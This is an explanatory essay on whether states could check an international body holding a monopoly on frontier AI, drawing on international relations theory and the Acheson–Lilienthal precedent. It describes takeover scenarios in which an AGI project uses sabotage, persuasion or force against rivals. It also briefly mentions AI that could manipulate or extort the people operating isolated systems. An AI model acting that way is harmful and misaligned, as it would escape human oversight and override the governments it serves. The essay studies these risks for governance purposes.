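# Could States Rebalance Against an International Authority With Superior AI?

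## An AI authority and the theory of balancing

An AI authority is an international body with a legal or practical monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and on its further development. No such body exists, but several writers have proposed one. Suppose a group of governments give up their own frontier programmes and pool their chips, money and researchers in a single organisation. Some years later, it has AI that no government can match, and some of its founders have come to fear what it may do, or what the states that dominate it may do through it. Could they still form a counter-coalition strong enough to check it, with or without help from states outside?

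The idea of a single international owner for a dangerous technology predates AI. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan drawn up for the US government, recommended that an international agency control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, but the plan failed. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) revives the idea under the name "International Monopoly". According to the paper, a monopoly has one large advantage over a treaty that caps what each state may build, because inspectors need not judge what every government is doing with its computers if nobody outside the monopoly has enough advanced chips to matter. Governments have so far gone no further than general appeals. When world leaders at the UN called in September 2026 for reining in the race to superintelligence, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence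 race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher Will MacAskill described one such body in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in January 2026. His plan is detailed enough to serve as a running example. He modelled it on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built the first global network of communications satellites.

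Writers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently. MacAskill means AI that can do nearly every economically useful task a human can do, at any level of skill and at lower cost. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), an earlier study of the satellite organisation, uses a less demanding definition. It requires AI to equal the best humans at nearly all economically relevant *cognitive* tasks, with no condition on cost. An authority could have AI that meets this second definition and still depend on people to build its chips and repair its power lines.

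The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later as non-founding members. Members would ban all frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. The draft treaty in the appendix is a little looser. It lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not be able to meaningfully automate AI research.

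Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the last 23% to later investors, including companies, which would get no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include the rules of conduct on which developers train the AI, its deployment, and any release of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

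The draft treaty adds treaty amendments and enforcement to the list of major decisions but leaves out the founders' rule, which lets any four founders block a major decision. Without that rule, the eight smaller founders would need allies with more than another 18% of the votes to block one. The United States can block a major decision with or without the rule. This imbalance is deliberate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a bargain in which Washington runs the project from day to day and other countries have real influence over a small number of decisions, because a more equal project would be harder to agree on and slower to act.

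States that stay outside the project but stop training frontier models would count as "in good standing". They would receive cheap, restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a promise that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other outside state would lose its AI-related trade.

Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If the technique proves feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill intends these measures to stop the United States from seizing the project once AGI exists. He concedes that the United States could plausibly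 refuse the switches, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

MacAskill expects many of the specifics to be wrong, does not plan to take the research further, and has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it down. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner.

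Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in all but name, "unless quickly checked by other actors". By default, the paper notes, the project's governing board would have the last word on how its AGI behaves. If AI then began to improve itself very fast, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

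### How states respond to a stronger power

International relations theory about such checks starts from anarchy, which means that no government stands above the states, as Defense Priorities (2024), an American foreign-policy think tank, explains. The term does not imply disorder. States generally want to remain independent, so they seek at least security. Because no higher authority will protect them, a state that sees another becoming more powerful has to protect itself.

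According to balance-of-power theory, states in this position will tend to balance. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Kenneth Waltz, the founder of structural realism, described two ways of doing so. States can build up their own strength (internal balancing) or form alliances (external balancing). Waltz's examples are the coalitions that opposed Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. He expected balances to return after every disruption but admitted that the theory cannot predict when. This limitation matters much more if the stronger side's lead grows by the month than it does in a slow-moving rivalry between empires.

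States do not always balance against a stronger actor. They may instead side with it, which is called bandwagoning. The obvious motive is safety, but Schweller argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that a state may also hope to share in the winnings. The benefits that MacAskill proposes for countries in good standing would appeal to both motives.

Soft balancing lies between armed opposition and acceptance. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, used the term for states using international institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy to delay, frustrate and undermine a stronger state's policies without challenging its military superiority. The standard case is the Iraq war of 2003, when France, Germany, Russia and China refused to authorise the American-led invasion at the United Nations. Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, explained that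 these states went no further because none of them feared that American power would end its existence as a sovereign state. Other scholars doubted that much balancing of any kind was happening. Paul's explanation still suggests that states might take harder measures if they did fear for their sovereign existence, and an authority close to a decisive strategic advantage could well give them that fear.

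Scholars speak of hegemony when one actor is so much more powerful than the others that they accept its leadership or cannot contest it. A hegemon can prevent balancing as well as provoke it. Waltz's example is Western Europe, where in 1991 the United States used NATO to contain French and German plans for a separate European defence. This example counts against the expectation that members of an AI authority would restrain it from within, because the dominant member used a shared institution to stop its partners from building an independent capacity.

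A state can balance against a rival and still lose. For this reason, Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, separated theories of balancing, which concern what states do, from balance-of-power theory, which predicts that an equilibrium will result. He found strong grounds in the four books he reviewed for rejecting the idea that equilibrium is the normal condition of world politics. Evidence that governments would resist an AI authority therefore does not show that they would succeed.

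### Why an AI authority is an unusual opponent

Scholars built theories of balancing around rising states. Napoleonic France, for example, had a population to tax and conscript, and land to feed an army. An AI authority may have no population or land of its own. Under MacAskill's plan, it would consist of a board, a staff, contracts with AI companies, and data centres on its members' soil. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring. They argue that a body with a monopoly on AI might lack the physical force to become a hegemon, just as a scientific agency that held nuclear material would have no means of delivering a warhead. But they add that this reassurance could fail if the body usurped power for itself, or if a state or group of states captured it and shut the others out.

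The authority's members supply its power, at least at the start. Waltz argues that strong states create all international institutions, and that the institutions' effects can be traced back to those states' capabilities and intentions. On this view, a coalition against "Intelsat for AGI" would be a coalition against its majority shareholder, the United States, and the theory of balancing would apply with little change. The view is persuasive as long as the authority needs what its members provide, but it would lose its basis if AI replaced the workers, soldiers and suppliers the authority had depended on.

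The authority's opponents may also sit on its board. Unlike the members of the coalition against Napoleon, they could then vote on their rival's decisions and might hold a switch that could disable its AI. But in exchange for their seats, members would have given up frontier training of their own. In ordinary international politics, a worried state can usually rearm without breaking the law. A member that started a frontier programme would immediately breach the treaty, and would start from behind. An outsider that started one would lose its good standing and its AI trade.

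States trying to balance against an international AI authority would also have fewer potential allies. If a single country led in AI, others might preserve the balance of power by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need to get access to the model weights. Forethought thinks this is less likely against a consortium of governments, which would have more military and economic power, could contain the entire chip supply chain, and would leave fewer states outside to act as adversaries. The features that make a multilateral project attractive as a guard against rule by one country also reduce the number of states that could balance against it.

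### Who might oppose it

In *Doctor Frankenstein's International Organizations* (2012), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman describes a general form of this difficulty, the "Frankenstein problem", in which states create a body to serve their interests and may then find it acting against them. States can control the body when they act together, but it can often act on its own when they disagree. It therefore matters a great deal which governments object, and three cases need separate treatment.

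*Outsiders.* A coalition of non-members most resembles historical balancing coalitions. Its governments never accepted the authority's rules, or accepted only the ban on frontier training. They command their own armies, and some have nuclear weapons. They lack votes and inside knowledge, and they may also lack advanced chips, since MacAskill's plan would have suppliers refuse to sell to countries not in good standing.

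*A minority of members.* Dissenting members know more and may control something the authority needs, such as the chipmaking machines that come from the Netherlands. They are weaker legally and politically, because the authority would be carrying out the majority's wishes and they would be breaking an agreement. Under the voting rules of "Intelsat for AGI", this minority could include every shareholder except the United States, since the others together hold only 48% of the vote on ordinary decisions.

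*A majority whom the authority ignores.* Here the governments with legal control order a halt, and the managers, the AI systems or the state that hosts the data centres refuse to comply. The coalition has the law on its side but needs a physical means of enforcement. Under MacAskill's rules a majority of the votes must include the United States, so the coalition would contain the strongest member and could reach half of the data centres, unless the host's own forces had joined the defiance. However, the authority would already believe that it could defy all of these governments.

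### What would count as success

"Rebalancing" can mean anything from giving the authority a credible warning to ending it, and a coalition too weak to achieve one of these aims may be strong enough to achieve another.

The least demanding aim is to deter abuse. The coalition needs to be able to do enough harm that the authority, or the states behind it, would expect to lose by overreaching. It does not need to match the authority's AI. Governments that could reliably shut down a large part of the authority's data centres might deter it even if they had no frontier models.

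A coalition might instead try to force concessions, such as a larger share of the votes, outside inspection or limits on military use. Weak states have tried this before. Friedman and Long's *Soft Balancing in the Americas* describes how Latin American governments between 1898 and 1936 tried to end the far stronger United States' repeated interventions by establishing international norms against them. The original Intelsat is an example from inside an institution. As Forethought recounts, the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and an American company, COMSAT, managed the system. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network, but realised that their technology was not good enough and bargained instead. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT.

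That was a substantial shift of power, though it fell far short of parity. But the 1964 agreement had required the renegotiation from the start, and the United States expected to lose ground in it. Its lead in satellites also did not give it the means to overpower its partners if it disliked the result. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant member will honour a promise to share control when the stakes are moderate, but rather weak evidence about a body on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage.

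Restoring rough parity would create a "balance of power" in the stricter sense, a fairly even distribution of strength. The coalition would need its own frontier AI, with the chips, electricity and researchers to keep improving it. Parity would also undo much of the authority's purpose by bringing back a competitor. MacAskill wants a monopoly, at least for a short time, so that the developer can slow down at dangerous moments without a competitor close behind.

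The last aim is to remove the authority, by dissolving it or destroying its facilities. In "Intelsat for AGI", the United States could block a lawful dissolution, because amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes. Dissolution would also not settle who holds the AI, because trained models can outlast the organisation that made them. A coalition that abolished the authority without securing the weights and the data centres might hand the monopoly to whoever had them at the time. The United States would be the most likely to gain it, because half of the data centres would be on its soil.

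## The view that states would rebalance

On this view, governments that came to fear an AI authority would resist it, as European states resisted Napoleon, and it would eventually lose its dominance. Waltz and Christopher Layne, another American realist, developed this reasoning about states, without AI in mind. Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) argues that balances of power tend to form whether or not anyone intends them. In 1993 both men applied this to the United States, the only superpower left after the Soviet collapse, and predicted that new great powers would soon rise to match it.

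In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that both forecasts had been wrong, but he still thought the reasoning was correct and suggested that China's rise might gradually be confirming it. His explanation of the error reveals assumptions that the original argument left implicit.

### The argument, premise by premise

With those assumptions included, the argument has five premises.

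1. *No government stands above the states, so each must protect itself.* An AI authority would put more strain on this premise than an ordinary great power does, since its members would have accepted a body with the right to forbid them something. Layne accepts that complete hegemony would replace anarchy with hierarchy. But he adds that no state has ever completely controlled the international system, so hegemony is a matter of degree. The members of "Intelsat for AGI" would be subordinate in frontier AI and would still run their own armies, taxes and police. If the authority broke its word, they would have no higher body to appeal to.

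2. *States put their survival as independent states first.* Governments would therefore give up cheap AI services and a share of the profits if they believed that keeping them would cost them their self-government. Layne thinks that even a lesser fear can be enough. He describes "leash-slipping", in which states that do not expect the hegemon to attack them still build up their forces so that they can run an independent foreign policy. A member of an AI authority might keep a national research team and a stock of chips for the same reason.

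3. *States cannot be sure how a much stronger actor will behave later.* Waltz argued that weaker states will worry about a dominant power's future conduct even while it behaves with restraint. He also expected its conduct to become less steady, because a state that faces no serious threat can afford to be capricious. With an AI authority, governments would have to guess at the intentions of future boards and of future American administrations, and also at the behaviour of AI systems that do not yet exist. Enforcement could deepen their suspicion. Layne argues that hegemons have to keep knocking down potential rivals, and that American attempts to stay ahead made other states more wary. An AI authority would have the suppression of rivals in its founding treaty.

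4. *Enough states have the means to resist.* The National Interest's *Less is More*, which gives the argument the name "hegemonic instability theory", expects the pressures of anarchy to move only "states that can do so". Waltz blamed a lack of means for the slow response to American power after 1991. Earlier great wars had left several great powers standing, and they could form a new balance quickly. The end of the Cold War did not. Layne similarly found that Russia, China, Germany and Japan had all had internal problems that held them back.

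5. *States can use those means before the stronger actor stops them.* Layne concluded that he and Waltz had overlooked how much harder it is to balance against an established hegemon than against a rising one. The founders of an AI authority would be strongest relative to it on the day they signed the treaty, when they would also have the least reason to fear it.

If all five premises hold, a large imbalance of power should not last. Waltz also had a reason to expect an international body in particular to lose power. He agreed with the political scientist Stephen Krasner that treaties and institutions must stay close to the real distribution of national capabilities or "court failure". His example is the Bretton Woods monetary system, which the United States abandoned in 1971 once it no longer served American interests. By this reasoning, an AI authority would be fragile if its legal powers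 went far beyond what its members' economies and armies could support. The example is less reassuring for the smaller members, however, because in 1971 the strongest member abandoned an institution that had no power of its own, whereas in "Intelsat for AGI" the smaller members might need to restrain the strongest one.

### Why superior AI might not bring superior power

Members of an AI authority would have given up frontier AI, so the premise about means depends on what they could do without it. Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks they could do a good deal. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), an essay for Perry World House, the university's centre for global affairs, argues that the first country to field AGI would gain a real but limited military advantage. It considers separately whether AGI might make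 better decisions than people and whether it might make faster ones.

Weisiger's argument about good decisions begins with unpredictability. Opponents in war learn to vary what they do, so that no single plan beats them reliably. Suppose a defender can hold only one of two mountain passes and chooses by a secret coin toss. An attacker that must also choose one pass will run into the defenders half the time, no matter how intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would fall. If they had realised sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. AGI might have found the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

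An army that gathers its forces in one place makes them easier to destroy. Defenders can disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time. AGI might find the most efficient way through such a defence, but Weisiger expects that even this would consume a lot of resources. He thinks AGI is most likely to outperform people in cyberwar, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless even there, because some critical systems are not connected to outside networks.

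Speed could matter more. AGI might direct swarms of drones faster than any human staff could react, or track everything that moves on a battlefield. Weisiger counters with the war in Ukraine, where each side has responded to the other's drones with jamming and simple netting. Whatever gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's main target, and modern firepower is so intense that no system survives for long. An army that relied on AGI would therefore have to keep replacing its equipment, and its rate of production would limit how much it gained from making decisions faster.

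Even if the army won, it would still have to get people to obey. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. Weisiger doubts that AI propaganda would solve this problem, because people who suspected that a message came from the enemy's AI might resist harder.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that better ideas do not remove hard limits on collective action, in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House. If AGI produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and organise production, and an army would then have to learn to use the swarm. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and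 have information they do not share. Fearon also expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring invasion.

According to these arguments, an organisation could have by far the best AI and still be unable to dominate the world, because states would keep most of the factories, soldiers and territory, and their citizens might be willing to fight.

These arguments have limits. Acting unpredictably protects defenders only from an opponent's foresight, and an attacker with enough troops for both mountain passes gets through every time. If AI let the authority produce weapons far faster than its opponents, the coin toss would not help them. Fearon's bottleneck is people and organisations, so it would ease to the extent that AI and robots did the work, and he expects AI to advance the automation of production. He also concedes that he has no good answer to an AI that could manipulate or extort the people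 who run an isolated computer system, which undercuts Weisiger's confidence in cutting such systems off.

Weisiger also writes about a first mover whose rivals keep improving their own AI, whereas an AI authority would be a monopolist that could forbid rivals from doing so. He is most optimistic about advanced militaries that already use AI below the level of AGI, and he expects militaries without effective AI to fall further behind. A counter-coalition would therefore need good AI of its own, though not necessarily the best. MacAskill's draft treaty would let members train models below its computing threshold. Access to the authority's models would be a poor substitute for members' own AI, because the authority could withdraw it in a crisis.

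### Denying victory and reaching parity

A coalition that fell well short of parity might still keep the authority from winning, by ensuring that any attempt to subdue its members would fail or do the authority more harm than good. The optimistic view requires only this, which is much easier to achieve than parity.

Suppose the authority orders a government to close an illegal data centre and the government refuses. To win, the authority, or the states acting for it, must find the data centre, disable it and stop the government from building another. The government wins if it can keep one running. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack, so a coalition might hold out against an opponent with much better technology.

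But a coalition that wanted to dissolve the authority or seize its data centres might have to attack, in which case the authority would have the defender's advantage, and it could have AI-assisted defences of its own. If member states could deny the authority victory, that could deter it from using force against them. It might also win them concessions, if the authority needed something they could withhold. It would not by itself give them frontier AI or remove the authority. It would also offer little protection against domination without invasion, for example through control of the AI services that a country's economy had come to depend on.

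A coalition can also lose the ability to deny the authority victory. In an example with invented numbers, a coalition can hold out as long as the authority is no more than three times as strong, and the authority is now twice as strong. If that ratio doubles every ten years, the coalition has nearly six years before it can no longer hold out, but if the ratio doubles every year, it has seven months.

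### A tendency without a timetable

The premises about fear and means are in some tension, because a more powerful AI gives governments more reason to resist the authority but also makes it harder to resist. Rebalancing therefore requires an authority that is frightening enough to unite governments against it but still weak enough for them to stop.

In Waltz's theory, states do not have to wait until they are in danger to rebalance. Unbalanced power makes them uneasy about the future, so they may begin to strengthen themselves while they can still counter the stronger actor. But acting together is difficult. In 2000, Waltz judged that the European Union had the population, resources, technology and military capabilities of a great power but could not use them, because its members had to agree on every important foreign and military decision. A counter-coalition could have the same problem.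 Its governments would have to agree on how dangerous the authority was and who should take the first risk, while some of them were still benefiting from membership in the authority.

The theory gives no dates because it describes only the pressures that the international system puts on states. Waltz left it to other theories to explain how particular governments respond. Mearsheimer, a fellow realist, objected to this in *Reckless States and Realism*. Because the actions of the great powers largely determine international outcomes, he did not see how a theory that cannot predict those actions could reliably predict the outcomes.

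Waltz's 1979 book contains a possible reply. States that fail to protect themselves suffer for it, others learn from their example, and so the system rewards balancing even if many governments act foolishly. This is a reasonable account of what happens among many states over several generations. It is much less reassuring about an AI authority, because states that failed to restrain one might have no later chance to apply what they learned.

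A long delay did not matter much to Waltz. He thought the new balance was emerging slowly, but that in historical perspective it would come "in the blink of an eye". He thought China was the most likely to restore it, and expected China's economy to double every eight to ten years. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* describes a world that has moved from one leading power to two, but more than thirty years after the Soviet collapse. At that pace, the balance would return long after the date by which MacAskill wants a permanent settlement.

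A delay does no lasting harm if the weaker states can still catch up afterward. According to Layne, every American administration since the early 1990s had tried to prevent new great powers from emerging, and China grew anyway. An AI authority that controlled the supply of advanced chips, and whose AI did much of the world's research, would have more direct ways to hold weaker states back.

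## The view that a large lead would prevent rebalancing

Waltz and Layne forecast in 1993 that new great powers would soon rise to match the United States. Six years later, the political scientist William Wohlforth disagreed. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), he argued that a unipolar world, in which one state is far more powerful than any other, could be both durable and peaceful. He thought American dominance was more likely to end because the United States lost interest in world affairs than because other states challenged it.

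### The threshold

Wohlforth explained the mechanism in a later chapter, *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002). States balance only if they expect to lose less security, status and prosperity by doing so than by siding with the strongest state or standing aside. In any group of states, there is therefore a threshold of concentrated power beyond which the others would lose too much by balancing against the strongest. A state near parity with others should expect more resistance as it grows stronger, but growing stronger makes a state safer once it has passed the threshold.

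An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose successful resistance is worth 80 to a government, after subtracting what it loses by resisting, and failed resistance is worth 0.

| The authority's lead | Value of going along | Chance that resistance succeeds | Value of resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 80% | 64 |
| Medium | 40 | 60% | 48 |
| Very large | 10 | 10% | 8 |

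The government resists only when the lead is medium. A small lead does not frighten it enough to make resistance worthwhile. A very large lead frightens it far more, but its chance of success has fallen even faster than the value of going along. Waltz's prediction describes the step from a small lead to a medium one, and Wohlforth's describes the step from medium to very large. Governments stop resisting at a very large lead only if the authority leaves them something to lose. If going along were worth nothing, they would resist whatever their odds, though with a one-in-ten chance of success they would usually fail.

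Wohlforth's main historical example is Napoleon, whose defeat usually serves as evidence for balancing. He imagines a debate in London in May 1811, after five coalitions against France had failed. Napoleon ruled Spain, Italy and much of Germany, and Austria and Prussia were his satellites. Russia, the only other empire still able to resist, was collaborating with him against Britain. The sixth coalition succeeded only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and his campaigns there and in Spain had shown other governments that France was weaker than they had thought. Wohlforth believes that a somewhat stronger and less reckless France might have dominated Europe for decades.

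### Why resistance gets harder

Balancing is difficult even below the threshold. Every state benefits when a coalition restores the balance, including those that contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Governments also tend to worry more about their neighbours than about the global distribution of power. Russia, for example, worked with Napoleon partly because Britain opposed its ambitions against the Ottoman Empire. States also give up some independence when they join an alliance, and the stronger the opponent, the more closely they have to bind themselves together.

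These obstacles grow once the leader's dominance is established. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth point out that balance-of-power theory developed from efforts to stop states from rising, and that for three centuries no theorist asked what the theory implied when one state was already dominant. By the time a leader's dominance is established, other governments have built their armed forces, arms industries and foreign policies around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Members of an AI authority would be in this position from the start because they would have closed their own frontier programmes.

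For about two decades, American dominance fitted the theory well. Brooks and Wohlforth calculate that the United States' share of military spending by the major powers rose from 47% in 1991 to 66% in 2006. No coalition formed to match it. They also cite research finding that China's leaders chose to avoid a direct challenge in the mid-1990s because they recognised how far behind they were. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that a counterweight was unlikely, but they do not say it was impossible.

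China nevertheless kept growing. In a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, notes that American officials say they can no longer meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, and that they are trying to enlist India and Japan against China. The institute argues that a state that still dominated the world alone would not need their help.

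The threshold can therefore explain why weaker states avoid a confrontation, but they can still grow until the leader falls back below it. Wohlforth also gives no figure for the threshold, which varies with the number of states and their location. Because he defines a unipolar system as one in which balancing is prohibitively costly, one can always conclude from any balancing that occurs that the leader had not passed the threshold. Governments dealing with an AI authority would have no reliable way to tell in advance how close it was to the threshold.

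### Bostrom's singleton

Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes how a leader might stay above the threshold. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external, and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, could also be a singleton if nobody could thwart its plans.

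Bostrom thought a singleton could arise if one actor gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI. That actor could then use its technology to prevent others from catching up, especially in fields that mattered for its security. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* develops this possibility for the first project to build superintelligent AI. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could shut down a competing laboratory or deny it chips, whereas the United States, even when it was dominant, could not stop China's economy from growing.

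Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would also escape some of the pressures that ordinarily correct bad government. In a world of many states, a state with ruinous policies may fall behind its competitors, lose people to emigration or face intervention from abroad. The competition that Waltz expected to reward balancing would end too. Bostrom adds that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

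Bostrom considered it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and cited the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, nation states and multinational organisations. This trend is weak evidence about an AI authority, because it took thousands of years and has not yet produced a government above the states. He also mentioned technologies that might work against a singleton, such as cryptography.

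### From AGI project to world government

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to international projects in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. They assume that developers can align AGI, meaning they can make it pursue the aims they choose. If a project's governing board has the final say on those aims, it also controls the later systems that the AGI helps to build.

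The second step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. The project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. It could use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar call these examples speculative but plausible.

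At that point, the project decides what happens to the world. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but other governments could not force it to. They would have had to restrain the project while its lead was still growing, because in this scenario, unlike in Waltz's theory, balancing late would achieve nothing.

Automating the economy would also solve a problem that Wohlforth's theory raises for an AI authority. He stresses that American dominance covered economic, military and technological power. If a leader is strong in only one field, others can try to make different fields count for more. Brooks and Wohlforth think NATO overcame the usual difficulties of balancing partly because its Soviet opponent was competitive mainly in conventional land forces. An AI authority's lead would also be narrow at first, unless the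 United States backed the authority with its other strengths. The lead would broaden if AI could turn superior research into factories, weapons and wealth. Weisiger and Fearon doubt that this would happen easily, so much of their disagreement with MacAskill and Hadshar is about how quickly a lead in AI would spread to other fields.

Forethought's conclusion depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed matters because coalitions take time to organise. The coalition that beat Napoleon was the sixth attempt, and governments might not get a second attempt against a project whose AI went from AGI to superintelligence within a year. Scale is how far progress goes before it slows. If progress soon plateaued, even a fast project would have only a temporary lead, because others could catch up. Concentration is how far the project can make this progress without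 outsiders. A project that still had to buy chips or equipment from other countries would give them a chance to bargain.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue only that present evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated. They also list other outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. Models of compounding leads are meant to narrow this uncertainty, but the argument is best read as a conditional claim that ordinary balancing will come too late if progress is fast, large and concentrated enough.

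### How membership removes potential opponents

Forethought considers a private company the least likely type of organisation to become a world government, because the company's own government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A state-led project has no government above it, so the pressure would have to come from other countries. If the project were multilateral, some of those countries would already be part of it.

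When a state joins the authority, its resources are added to one side of the balance and subtracted from the other. The effect can be large. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, the United States spent nearly twice as much on its military in 2006 as the other six major powers combined. Three of those six, Britain, Japan and Germany, would be founders of "Intelsat for AGI". If their budgets had counted on the American side, that side would have outspent China, France and Russia by nearly five to one. China has become much stronger since, and military budgets do not measure strength in AI. Britain, Japan and Germany were also already American allies, so they probably would not have joined a coalition against Washington anyway.

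The supply chain may therefore matter more than the armies. If the Netherlands stayed outside an American project, it could refuse to sell the machines that make advanced chips. As a founder, it would have agreed to supply the project and to deny the machines to countries not in good standing. An outside coalition would then lose both a possible member and its best means of pressure. But absorption would be incomplete under MacAskill's plan because Taiwan, which produces most of the world's most advanced chips, is not a founder. The Dutch factories would also still be in the Netherlands, so the Dutch government could break its agreement with the authority.

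### Would the authority act as one?

The members of a multilateral authority could come to fear one another, and a divided authority might be unable to use its lead. But Bostrom writes that a singleton could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent". The authority could therefore remain a single actor despite constant quarrels if the members that lost a vote obeyed the result, but not if one of them withheld chips or refused to let inspectors in.

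MacAskill and Hadshar regard the members' ability to oppose one another as an advantage. They give a deliberately simple model in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), the forum version of their paper. They assume a 20% chance that the leader of any one democratic country would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would have to cooperate to succeed, the chance that all four would try is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

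The model assumes that each country's politics is independent of the others', so the risk is higher if the same crisis or political movement affects several members at once. The risk also depends on how many leaders would actually have to cooperate. In "Intelsat for AGI", the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. If those decisions were enough to take control, only one leader would be needed and the risk would go back up to 20%.

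A unanimity rule could paralyse an AI authority, as it has the European Union. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the union's combined economy, though larger than the American one, did not produce comparable military power because its members guard their autonomy against one another as well as against outsiders. The weighted voting in "Intelsat for AGI" would make paralysis less likely by giving the United States most of the control. The smaller members would then have more reason to fear the United States and fewer legal means of stopping it.

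If the authority did split and each side had the model weights, working data centres and a supply of chips, the two might balance each other, but doing so would revive the race that the authority was meant to end. If one side kept all three, the split would only remove that side's critics from the board.

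## The view that the balance must be built in at the start

Waltz expected states to restore a lost balance eventually, whereas MacAskill and Hadshar fear that a fast enough AI project would leave states no time to do so. A third view is that the founders can build in the balance before the project has a lead, by deciding where its facilities are located, who can shut them down and what each state keeps for itself. If they choose well, a later coalition would already have the means to check the authority and would not have to build them when its opponent was already stronger. Otherwise, the coalition's prospects would be little better than those of a state facing Bostrom's singleton.

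### The strategic balance of 1946

The classic plan of this kind concerned atomic energy. In January 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on international control. Acheson turned to a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The board included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and in March it delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

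*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors alone could not police national atomic programmes. If governments promised to mine uranium only for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each government meant to do with it. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous parts of the industry: the uranium and thorium mines, the refineries, the large reactors that make plutonium, the plants that separate bomb-grade uranium, and the stockpiles. Any such plant in national hands would then be illegal whatever its purpose, so finding one would be warning enough.

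A government might take over the Authority's plants on its own territory. The existing American plants were all in the United States, so other governments could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The consultants wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". Each host country could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity, but the choice of host countries would depend on security.

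*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains what would happen if a host sent its army to seize a plant. The Authority's guards would be little more than a token force and could not defend it, but everyone would see the seizure and understand it. Because the Authority would have kept its stockpiles small and, where possible, in forms unsuitable for weapons, the host would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other states could meanwhile take over the plants on their own soil and begin to arm, so the aggressor would have broken the treaty without gaining a head start.

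The consultants designed this balance to guard against an aggressive state, or the collapse of the Authority or the United Nations. They were not worried about an Authority that wanted to rule its members, but the same arrangement would have restrained one. Although the Authority was to do its own research on atomic explosives and stay better informed than any government, it would have had no army that could defend its plants against the states that hosted them. An AI authority on this model could have the best AI in the world and still depend on governments that could seize its data centres.

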